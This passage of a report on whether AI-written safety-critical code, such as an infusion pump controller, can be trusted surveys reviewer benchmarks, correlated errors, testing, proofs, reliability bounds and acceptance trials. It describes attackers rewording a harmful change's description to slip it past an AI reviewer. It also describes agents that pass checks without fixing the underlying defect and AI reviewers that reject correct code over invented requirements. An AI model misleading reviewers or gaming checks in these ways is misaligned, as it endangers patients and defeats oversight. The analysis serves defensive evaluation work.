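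Planting known defects is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors. The company can take defects that testers found in the agent's earlier modules and put them into copies of its new ones, then do the same with the team's defects and code. Reviewers shouldn't know which modules contain planted defects, and the copies must never go into a product. The planted defects should include silent wrong values and missing limits, because reviewers who catch most obvious mistakes may still miss dangerous ones.

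Small trials can mislead. If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted defects in human code and 16 of 40 in the agent's, the yields are 60% and 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. The company needs about 100 planted defects in each kind of code to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and more if the same few reviewers examine them all. It could plant the defects over a year of ordinary reviews, which would also show whether the yield falls as reviewers get used to the agent.

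## Checks beyond human review: AI reviewers, coding rules, tests and proof

If human reviewers find about half the defects in a module, other checks have to find most of the rest. A company can have an AI system review the code, run a tool that enforces coding rules, test the program, or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. How much each check adds depends on the share of defects it finds and on whether it misses the same ones as the author and the earlier checks.

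### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and lists the problems it finds. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark for such reviewers. It contains 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each task is a change with a defect that people confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer caught the defect before the merge in half of the open-source tasks, and somebody found it afterwards in the other half.

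The researchers gave each AI reviewer the project's code and the change, without mentioning a defect. The reviewer listed its findings in order of severity and passed if one of the top five described the known defect. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the defects that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found later. Its average was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

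AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the defects in the private code were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To see the others, a reviewer needed to check other files, know the project or run the program. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. A pump maker's code is also private and depends on device-specific knowledge, so the lower results are a better indication of how AI reviewers would perform on it. The open-source projects were in Python, Rust, C#, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, so they don't show how well AI reviewers handle the C code in a motor controller.

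These percentages are not directly comparable with the yields of human inspection. The AI found 72% of the defects and human reviewers had caught 50%, but the 50% reflects how the researchers chose the tasks: half had a defect that a reviewer had caught, and half had one that reviewers had missed. The benchmark also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet, which are probably harder to find. The AI gets five attempts to name the one known defect in each task, and nobody counted how many of its other findings were wrong.

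The most useful figure for the pump engineer is 64.2%, because calculating the remaining defects requires the AI reviewer's yield on defects that human reviewers missed. If human review leaves 50 defects in a module and an AI reviewer finds 64.2% of them, about 18 remain. This estimate is optimistic for the reasons above, and it assumes that somebody recognises each correct finding and acts on it.

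In the experiment with 29 professional developers, automated reviews did not help them find more serious defects, save them time or make them more confident. Those reviews came from much older models. Cihan and others, cited in the CRBugBench study, followed 4,335 pull requests at a company that used automated review. Developers acted on many of the comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. A company could ask people to finish their own reading before they see the AI's findings, so that the findings don't draw their attention away from other problems.

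### False alarms and misplaced trust

A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect, so the share of defects a reviewer catches means little without its rate of false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026) measured both in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by asking five models whether code met the written requirement. They used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a defective solution.

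On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2.4% of the defective solutions but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a corrected version, it accepted 0.6% of the defective solutions and rejected 36.0% of the correct ones. The same change of prompt raised GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct code from 26.2% to 73.2%. In nearly half of the explanations for these wrong rejections, the model claimed there was a mistake in the logic, and in another 14% it relied on requirements it had made up.

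Suppose 10 of a company's 100 functions are defective. At Sonnet 4.5's rates for the simplest prompt, the reviewer would flag about 10 defective functions and 24 correct ones, so about seven warnings in ten would be false. Engineers who investigate many false warnings may start to ignore the true ones. A rejection also doesn't prove that the model found the defect, since a model that rejects a quarter of correct code will reject some defective code for the wrong reason. All five models are well behind current ones, and the tasks were textbook exercises, so a company should measure its own reviewer's false-alarm rate.

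What the author wrote about the code can also mislead AI reviewers. In one CRBugBench task, a comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. Mitropoulos and others, cited by Zinovyeva and colleagues, showed that an attacker could exploit this. They reworded the description of a harmful change, tried it on a copy of the review system, and got the change past the reviewer in every case they tested. A company could therefore give the AI reviewer the approved requirement instead of the coding agent's account of what it did.

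### When author and checker make the same mistake

Safety engineers worried about shared errors long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best when the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on one million tests. They found that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

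Differences in difficulty can cause this among programmers, as they can among reviewers. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each version fails on 10% of the hard inputs, and that no version ever fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 100 million:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

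They actually fail together on one in 100,000, because both fail on 1% of the hard inputs:

1/1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1/100,000

That is 1,000 times as often as would be expected if failures were independent, but still only a tenth as often as a single version fails, so a second version does help.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it. For the most critical systems, it may also be impossible to settle by testing whether versions fail independently. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates such systems need. To show with 95% confidence that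 two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a joint failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years.

Interest in N-version programming has revived because AI models make extra versions easy to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to generate many programs from one specification. But the models were trained on much of the same code. Vallecillos-Ruiz and others (2025), as summarised by Zietsman (2026), found that several models often give the same plausible wrong answer. A majority vote then selects that answer and discards any correct ones. Choosing among the answers for their diversity worked much better.

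CRBugBench offers a rough measurement for reviewing. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34.4% of the defects that people had caught before merging. If three such reviews missed defects independently, all three would miss only about 4% of them (0.344³). But an agent that combined three reviews by the same model still missed 32.0%, and combining reviews from three different models missed 33.2%. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings or ranked them below the top five, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Even when the top ten findings were counted, both combinations missed about 30%.

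Zietsman's experiments in *Specification as Quality Gate* suggest which mistakes AI reviewers share. Each experiment used five short Python functions with one planted defect apiece, and each reviewer examined every function five times. Claude found all of the textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early, in every run. Of the defects that broke a rule of a particular profession, it found three in every run and another in four of the five. It always missed the last, a function that estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use. Each time, it flagged the order of the data instead and marked the method as correct.

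The last experiment gave five such defects to four AI reviewers. The table shows how many of the five runs found each one.

| Planted defect | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Accident code accepted as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
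| Wrong order of weights in a ship-number check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistake in an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all five runs on the fuel rule, Claude gave the swapped times as the official ones. Gemini gave the right times, so an AI reviewer from a different company can sometimes help. But no model caught the diagnosis error, and using more models of the same kind would probably not have changed that.

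These samples are tiny, and five runs of one model on one defect are not five independent results. Zietsman chose the defects to test the theory. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the four reviewers come from only three model families. No human reviewers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people would have done better, though a specialist in aircraft fuel probably would have and a general programmer probably wouldn't.

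An early set of functions accidentally included comments that stated the professional rules, and Zietsman had to remove the comments because the reviewer could compare the code with them. For the pump, the company should therefore give the AI reviewer the approved limits on dose and rate, which no model can know from its training. It should also test the reviewer on defects that its own coding agent has made. If the reviewer finds 70% of human mistakes but only 40% of the agent's, it shares some of the agent's errors, and the company should use 40% in its calculation.

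### Coding rules

Companies that write safety-critical software usually forbid parts of a programming language that often cause mistakes. The best-known rules for C and C++ come from MISRA, an association that began in the British motor industry. One rule forbids programmers from copying a number into a smaller variable without saying so explicitly in the code. Tools can check most of these rules automatically.

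In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five AI systems for C++ code to calculate checksums, which detect errors in transmitted data. The prompt required the code to comply fully with MISRA C++, but none of the five programs did.

| AI system | Lines of code | Rule violations | Did it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
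| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Google Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The ranking means little, partly because DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of example data, which the checker flagged once or twice for each number in it. Umer made only one request to each system, using free versions from early 2025, and gave no human programmer the same task. When Umer showed ChatGPT one of its violations and the rule it broke, ChatGPT corrected the line.

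That correction suggests that these counts matter little if the agent can run the checker itself. It can fix most violations before anyone sees the code, just as it fixes compiler errors. But it may remove the warning without fixing the defect. The rule about smaller variables would probably flag the pump's 16-bit multiplication, which overflows for large volumes. An agent could satisfy the rule by making the conversion explicit, and the pump would still run at 2.1 ml an hour instead of 125.

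A rule checker doesn't share the author's misunderstandings, because it applies the same fixed rules to all code. But the rules contain nothing about drugs or pumps, so code that rounds 90 minutes down to one hour can comply with all of them. There is no published yield for defects of this kind, and a company should assume that coding rules will find almost none of them.

### Tests

Testing finds about as many defects as inspection, and the published yields vary just as widely. In the studies Wagner surveyed, yields range from 7.2% to 89%, with a mean of 50% and a median of 47%. Tests designed from the requirements averaged 53%, and tests designed from the structure of the code averaged 55%. As with Wagner's inspection figures, these averages give a small experiment as much weight as an industry average.

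Most companies test in several stages. Capers Jones, whom Wagner cites, says that most forms of testing individually find less than 30% of defects, but that a professional test group can find more than 35% at each stage and more than 80% overall. Four stages at 35% would find 82% (1 − 0.65⁴) if each found the same share of the defects left by earlier stages. That assumption is generous, because earlier stages find the easier defects.

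The study that gave separate yields for code readers by type of defect also measured testing. The table compares them, using Wagner's figures.

| Type of defect | Code reading | Tests from requirements | Tests from code structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Control flow | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Interfaces | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Data handling | 21% | 28% | 27% |

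Testing makes up for weak code reading on control-flow defects, but not on data-handling defects. Even if readers and requirements-based tests missed defects independently, 57% of data-handling defects would get past both (0.79 × 0.72). Interface defects are a particular concern in AI-written code because an agent may call a real function but misunderstand what it returns. The data come from a single study done decades ago, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

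A reader can find a defect that a very large number of tests miss. In *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, Lim and colleagues had three two-person teams inspect four of the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The teams found an average of 46% of the known errors. They also found one that more than 1.1 million random tests had missed. A line divided by the distance between points A and C instead of the distance between A and B. The answer was wrong only when B and C were almost, but not exactly, level, and tests modelled on realistic use had never produced that case.

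So and colleagues also compared inspection with two automatic methods on the same programs. The three inspection teams together found 14 different errors. Comparing the outputs of different versions found 11, and extra checks that programmers had written into the code also found 11. Each automatic method found at least one error that the inspectors had missed, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check.

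Tests lose much of their value when the author of the code, whether a person or an AI agent, also writes them. If an agent works from the wrong assumption that the pump should round durations down to whole hours, its test will check for the same wrong rate and pass.

The problem may be worse with AI. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which model-written tests concentrated on the kinds of mistake that models make, while human mistakes were much more varied. Using a second model may not solve this, for the same reasons that apply to AI reviewers. It is safer to have an engineer write the expected results from the approved requirement before the agent starts.

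A test can also check a relationship that must always hold, so nobody has to work out each answer in advance. For the pump, the rate multiplied by the duration must equal the volume the nurse entered. At 90 minutes, the code that rounds down would deliver one and a half times that volume, and the test would fail. The agent may still write the rest of the tests, but those should count as part of its own work, not as an independent check.

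### What a proof establishes

A machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification allows, not just the inputs that somebody tested. An engineer first writes the requirement as a mathematical statement. For the pump, the statement might be that for every volume up to 1,000 ml and every duration from one minute to 24 hours, the module returns the volume times 60 divided by the number of minutes, to the nearest tenth of a millilitre. A tool then works through the program's logic and either confirms that the statement always holds or reports where the proof fails.

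The proof would fail on the pump's original code, because the 16-bit multiplication overflows at any volume above 109.2 ml. The tool also applies the same checks whoever wrote the code, and it uses none of the author's assumptions except those in the specification.

Those assumptions are the main weakness. If the statement leaves out a maximum rate, a pump without one passes. If it assumes that the duration is never zero, the proof does not cover a screen that lets a nurse enter zero. An agent that writes both the program and the specification can build the same misunderstanding into both, as it can with a program and its tests.

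A proof about the calculation also does not cover the machine that runs it. The motor may turn more slowly than the software commands, a sensor may fail, or radiation may change a value in memory. Timing usually needs separate analysis, because an ordinary proof that a braking calculation gives the right answer would not reveal that the answer arrives half a second too late to be useful. The compiler can also introduce an error when it translates the proved source code into processor instructions.

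### Pipelines that return failed checks to the model

Several groups have connected these checks to a code-writing model, so that the model tries again when its code fails. Wei and colleagues built a pipeline called FORGE that does this with proofs. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety system and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long.

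FORGE extracts a mathematical model from the Java code and gives it to three proof tools. One checks that each operation does what its specification requires. Another checks that the controller can't get stuck or loop forever without responding. The last proves rules about the states the controller can reach. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the language model, which revises the code.

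All 15 runs passed every check within three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. To find out whether the proofs mattered or only the repeated attempts, Wei and colleagues ran the pipeline another 15 times and showed the model only the results of compiling and extraction. Every one of those runs ended with code that failed at least one proof tool.

The first drafts were probably less dangerous than the 0 out of 30 result suggests. All ten single attempts at the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word in the proof tools, and all ten for the gas-leak robot failed to compile. Wei and colleagues describe one case in which a tool flagged a final state with no way out, which was harmless in the Java program. FORGE showed that a model can use failed proofs to produce code that passes them, but it did not measure how many defects remained.

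A pass can also be meaningless, because the statement proved may be true of any program. Early versions of FORGE sometimes gave the tools statements of this kind, and the tools proved them. Wei and colleagues rewrote the statements and added a check for empty ones. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that the extracted model behaves the same way as the Java, and a certifying authority would want evidence of that. The three controllers have similar designs, and a brake supplier would need a system like FORGE for C. Mukherjee and others, whom Wei and colleagues cite, have paired AI-written C programs with proofs.

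Automotive researchers have built similar loops that don't use proof. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used a small model that runs on a company's own computers to write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The code had to compile, satisfy a rule checker and pass unit tests before it drove a simulated car. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to reach the simulation, and about half of those attempts were spent on the unit tests.

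In the simulator, all three versions kept roughly 10 metres behind the car ahead and never braked harder than the limit of 5 metres per second squared. Whether 10 metres is safe depends on speed, since a car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 0.36 seconds. The requirements included a minimum gap that grows with speed, but the published graphs show only distance and acceleration, so readers can't check whether the cars kept that gap. Three runs of one function show that such a loop can work, but not how often its output would be defective. Kirchner and Knoll left mathematical proof for later work.

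Fakih and others (cited by Zinovyeva and colleagues) raised the share of successful programs for plant controllers from 47% to 72% by combining extra training with repeated verification. More than a quarter still failed, though the model was an older one.

At AUMOVIO, Zinovyeva and colleagues let engineers run the rule checker themselves, because an agent is poorly suited to decide whether code it wrote needs checking. Nine developers used the system on production projects for two weeks. They ran the checker on their own code as well as the AI's, and slightly more of them chose it as their most-used tool than chose code generation or editing. Only one said the generated code always conformed to the rules. The pilot relied on a survey and did not record how many defects the checker found.

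In all these loops, the agent revises its code until a check passes, so that check can no longer show how good the code is. If a module passes 200 tests after 16 attempts, the agent may have corrected the underlying mistake or only its effect on those tests. Kirchner and Knoll tried to prevent this by hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model. A company can go further and keep some tests that the agent never sees. If those tests find defects in 6 of 50 modules that had passed every other check, at least 12% of those modules still contain a defect. The company should record that figure before returning the results to the agent.

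## From remaining defects to a decision to deploy

A company that knows its defect densities and detection yields can estimate how many defects will remain in AI-written code at release. It then has to decide whether to release the code. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer is replacing the 50,000-line control program of an infusion pump, and either its own engineers or a coding agent could write the new one.

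### Counting what remains

The engineers introduce 20 defects per KLOC, or 1,000 in all. Review finds 60% of them, and testing finds 80% of those that review leaves:

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 80 remaining defects

The agent's code has the same density, but reviewers find only 30% of its defects:

1,000 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 140 remaining defects

The agent's program would reach hospitals with 75% more defects, although the agent made no more mistakes than the engineers. To match them, it would have to introduce fewer defects per KLOC (*x*):

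*x* × 50 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 80, so *x* ≈ 11.4

The manufacturer could also close the gap by raising the testing yield on the agent's code from 80% to about 89%, or by adding a check that finds 43% of the remaining 140 defects.

These results depend heavily on the yields. Published yields for careful code inspection range from about 20% to 70%, so the engineers' program could have from 60 to 160 remaining defects. The difference between 80 and 140 therefore means little unless the manufacturer has measured what share of defects its reviewers find in each kind of code.

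### When checks miss the same defects

The multiplication gives the wrong answer if the manufacturer measured the 80% testing yield on unreviewed code. Suppose 800 of the engineers' defects are ordinary and 200 are subtle, and that the two checks miss defects independently within each group.

| | Ordinary | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects introduced | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that review alone finds | 70% | 20% | 60% |
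| Share that testing alone finds | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Defects remaining after both | 12 | 128 | 140 |

The overall yields are still 60% and 80%, but 140 defects remain instead of 80. Reviewers have already removed most of the easy defects, so testing finds only 65% of the defects they missed.

Wagner notes that studies of detection methods often ignore this dependence, although it has a large effect on the result. Statisticians measure it as a covariance, which is positive when the defects that reviewers tend to miss are also the ones that tests tend to miss:

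share missed by both = (share missed by review × share missed by testing) + covariance

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.14. If testing were strongest where review is weakest, the covariance would be negative and fewer than 80 defects would remain.

Errors that the author shares with every checker are worse, because more checking of the same kind doesn't remove them. Suppose that 50 of the agent's 1,000 defects come from misread requirements, and that the AI reviewer and the agent's tests rely on the same misreadings. If the first check finds 60% of the other 950 defects and the second finds 80% of the rest, 76 of them remain, which makes 126 defects in total. A third check of the same kind that catches 80% of the 76 leaves about 15, but the 50 remain until somebody who reads the requirements correctly finds them.

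### Why 80 defects do not give a failure rate

Some defects cause failures every week and others almost never do. The best-known evidence is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the defects in Adams's data each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

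If the pump program followed that pattern, about 27 of its 80 remaining defects would cause failures this rarely. Together they would cause one failure in about 185 years of running. A single defect that caused a failure every month would produce about 2,200 times as many failures as all 27 combined.

Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise Adams's result in *Software metrics* by saying that a small proportion of hidden defects causes most failures. The data are old. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but says it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine use.

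In *Software reliability* (1982), Nagel and Skrivan also found that failure rates varied widely from one defect to another. In one program, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after they had removed one defect, 0.26% after three and 0.08% after six. Removing the second and third defects cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly 400, while removing the next three cut it by a factor of about 3.4.

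The number of defects that testers find is also a poor guide to which modules will fail. In a case study that Fenton and Neil describe, nearly all the defects found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in use. They suspected that testers had searched those modules more thoroughly, but had no record of testing effort to check this. The pump manufacturer therefore can't assume that a module where testers found many defects is the most dangerous, or that a program with 140 remaining defects will fail more often than one with 80.

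### A worst-case limit

The number of defects sets a rough ceiling on the failure rate once the program has been in use for a while. *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this ceiling for a program whose developers fix each defect as soon as it causes a failure.

Consider one defect that causes λ failures an hour. The chance that it stays hidden through *T* hours of use is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. If it shows itself, the developers remove it and it causes no more failures. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore λ × e^(−λ*T*). This is small if λ is large, because the defect has almost certainly gone, and also if λ is small, because the defect hardly matters. It is largest when λ = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*). For *N* defects:

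expected failure rate ≤ *N* ÷ (e*T*)

After 10,000 hours of use, the engineers' 80 defects could cause at most about 0.003 failures an hour, or one every 340 hours. The limit for the agent's 140 defects is about 0.005 failures an hour, or one every 194 hours. The true rates are probably much lower, because the limit assumes that every defect has the worst possible failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that defects' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

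The ceiling can also be too low, because it assumes that nurses keep using the pump in the same way and that each repair works and creates no new defect. A later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002), shows that the ceiling triples if a defect causes three failures before somebody fixes it.

They also mention safety-related systems in which only 3% to 10% of defects were hazardous. At those percentages, 2.4 to 8 of the engineers' 80 defects could cause a dangerous failure, and the limit for dangerous failures would be between 0.00009 and 0.0003 an hour.

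The limit does not depend on how many failures occurred. If the pump ran for 10,000 hours without failing, that is better evidence of its failure rate than the defect count. Eighty defects at the worst-case rate would almost certainly have caused dozens of failures in that time. From the failure-free running alone, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.0003 an hour, a tenth of the limit calculated from the 80 defects. Bishop and Bloomfield likewise prefer to rely on failure-free running when the estimated number of defects is large.

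Researchers disagree about whether any model is better than a worst-case one. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) reports on a search through the research papers that found none. Most models use the times at which testers found successive defects, but testers usually try to find as many defects as possible rather than use the software as customers do. Littlewood and Strigini were more hopeful about modest reliability targets. They thought that models fitted to failures under realistic use often predicted well, and that a company could check which ones did so for its own product.

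### What testing can show

A program that fails λ times an hour has an e^(−λ*T*) chance of running for *T* hours without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a company must test the program for about 3/λ hours without a failure, because a program with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing such a test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
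|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough for the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running, it would take 114 years on average to see the first failure.

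Fixing defects during testing doesn't solve the problem either, because each one takes longer to find than the last. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew only 3.6-fold. A repair can also introduce a new defect, so the company has to test the repaired program again before trusting it.

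Software that receives inputs slowly but can be run quickly in testing is an exception. Suppose that the pump calculates a dose rate once every eight hours, when a nurse starts a new infusion. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours then means 1 wrong answer in 1.25 million calculations, and ruling out that rate takes 3.75 million correct ones. At a tenth of a second each, that is 104 hours of testing. The test values must resemble what nurses enter, and something must check every answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test judged the answers correctly now mattered more. The exception doesn't cover the code that adjusts the pump's motor many times a second.

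These limits apply equally to code people write. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent's program only because no test has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

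But the agent's program could pass the same test as the engineers' program and still be less safe. A program that fails once in 10 million hours has a 99.9% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing, and one that fails a hundred times as often still has a 90% chance.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers reply that they never rely on testing alone. They also know how the team developed the software, what analysis of the code showed and how the team's earlier products performed.

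This reasoning helped to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s, as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. The regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and later tests supported it. Testing software on 4,602 demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that it meets a target of this size.

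A pump manufacturer could do the same by adding a mechanical limiter, so that patients depend less on the software. This would help whether engineers or the agent wrote the software.

Prior evidence has to be very strong before it supports a low failure rate by itself. Suppose that an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and cautiously claims only 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues show that even this claim doesn't follow. In the other 1% of cases the system might fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as:

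0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01, or 1 in 100

To justify 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% sure. If the expert is less sure than that, extensive testing without failures can make up some of the difference.

A team's record is weaker evidence about its next product than one might expect. If *n* earlier products from the same process all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). That gives 92% for engineers with ten successful pumps and 75% for an agent with two. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is harder to defend for an agent whose underlying model has changed since. Even if the two programs had the same number of remaining defects, the manufacturer would have better grounds for trusting the engineers' program.

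Another kind of prior evidence concerns the chance that a program has no dangerous defects. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence that a program has none, not evidence of any particular failure rate. This kind of evidence is most useful for small modules. At the average defect density of the engineers' program, a 1,000-line module has 1.6 remaining defects. If 5% of them are dangerous, the expected number of dangerous defects is 0.08, so the chance that there are none is at least 92%, however long the pump runs. For the agent's program, the same calculation gives at least 86%. But if the module calculates doses, half of its defects might be dangerous, and the engineers' minimum would fall to 20%.

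*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can, because the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule requires them to know whether a further precaution is worth its cost. Ashmore accepts that this won't be practical for every system, so standards are unlikely to require it. A company that only meets the standards may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

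### Designing the acceptance test

Since the manufacturer can't measure very low failure rates directly, its acceptance test has to compare the agent's defects with the engineers'. Finding no significant difference in a small trial doesn't show that the agent is as good as people, and assuming it does is the usual mistake. If 3 of the agent's 100 changes needed a fix, against 2 of the engineers' 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +5 percentage points, so the agent could be much worse.

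A non-inferiority test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the agent. In advance, the manufacturer sets a margin, the largest disadvantage it will tolerate. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below that margin.

**Outcome.** The manufacturer first decides what to count. One option is the share of merged changes that need a verified follow-up fix within 30 days. This can be measured during ordinary work and gives early results, because half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded over 30 days arrived in the first week. Whoever decides whether a later change really fixed an earlier one shouldn't know who wrote the earlier one.

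Undercounting defects makes this kind of test too easy to pass. Suppose the agent's true defect rate is 0.8 percentage points above the engineers', but the manufacturer notices only half the defects in each group. The measured gap is then 0.4 points. With enough code changes in the sample, the agent would pass a test with a margin of 0.5 points, even though the true gap is larger than that.

If the baseline is the 2.34% rate for people in public projects, a margin of half a percentage point would allow an agent a rate of up to 2.84%. That is five more fixes per 1,000 changes than people need, an increase of about a fifth. The manufacturer should choose the margin based on what those five defects could do to patients, not on how many changes it can examine.

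**Sample size.** If the agent is in fact exactly as good as people, the number of changes needed from each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.0234 × 0.9766 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 14,300

The 1.96 gives an agent whose disadvantage equals the margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives an agent with no disadvantage an 80% chance of passing. The table shows how the number changes with the margin and the agent's true rate.

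| Margin (percentage points) | Agent's true rate | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.34% (equal) | 57,400 |
| 0.5 | 2.59% (slightly worse) | 60,400 |
| 0.5 | 2.34% (equal) | 14,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.84% (better) | 3,200 |
| 1.0 | 2.34% (equal) | 3,600 |
| 2.0 | 2.34% (equal) | 900 |

An agent that is clearly better than people can pass with far fewer code changes than one that is only as good. The agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied in 2025 would have failed at a margin of 0.5 points. Their rate was 1.34 points higher than people's, and the interval, roughly 0.4 to 2.3, extends well above that margin.

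If defects cluster in certain modules, the manufacturer could need twice as many changes. It should also set the number beforehand, because a manufacturer that checks the results every month and stops as soon as the agent passes is much more likely to accept a bad agent by luck.

A maker of infusion pumps will never have 14,300 comparable changes from each group, but it can count the defects that remain after review and before testing, which are more common. Suppose it divides the work into tasks of 500 lines, and the engineers' code averages 4 of these defects per task. If a thorough search can find nearly all of them, a trial with a margin of 1 defect per task, or 25%, needs only 63 tasks from each group. Counting the defects that remain after testing would require 314 tasks from each group at the same 25% margin. Because the smaller trial leaves out testing, the manufacturer would have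 to measure separately whether its tests find the same share of defects in both kinds of code.

**Severity rule.** An agent could pass on the total number of defects and still make more of the dangerous ones. Rejecting it after a single silent wrong dose would guard against this, but might set a standard that people don't meet. If engineers make an average of one such defect in every 5,000 changes, they have about a 94% chance of making at least one in 14,300 changes.

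Dangerous defects are also too rare for their own non-inferiority test. If none turned up in 14,300 of the agent's changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,800. After 63 tasks without one, it could be nearly 1 in 20.

A workable rule is to pause at each dangerous defect. The manufacturer then finds out why every check missed it, searches the rest of the agent's code for the same mistake and adds a check that would have caught it. If the same kind of defect appears again, the agent fails, regardless of its total number of defects. The engineers' code should go through the same procedure, which will also show whether the rule is realistic.

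### When to repeat the comparison

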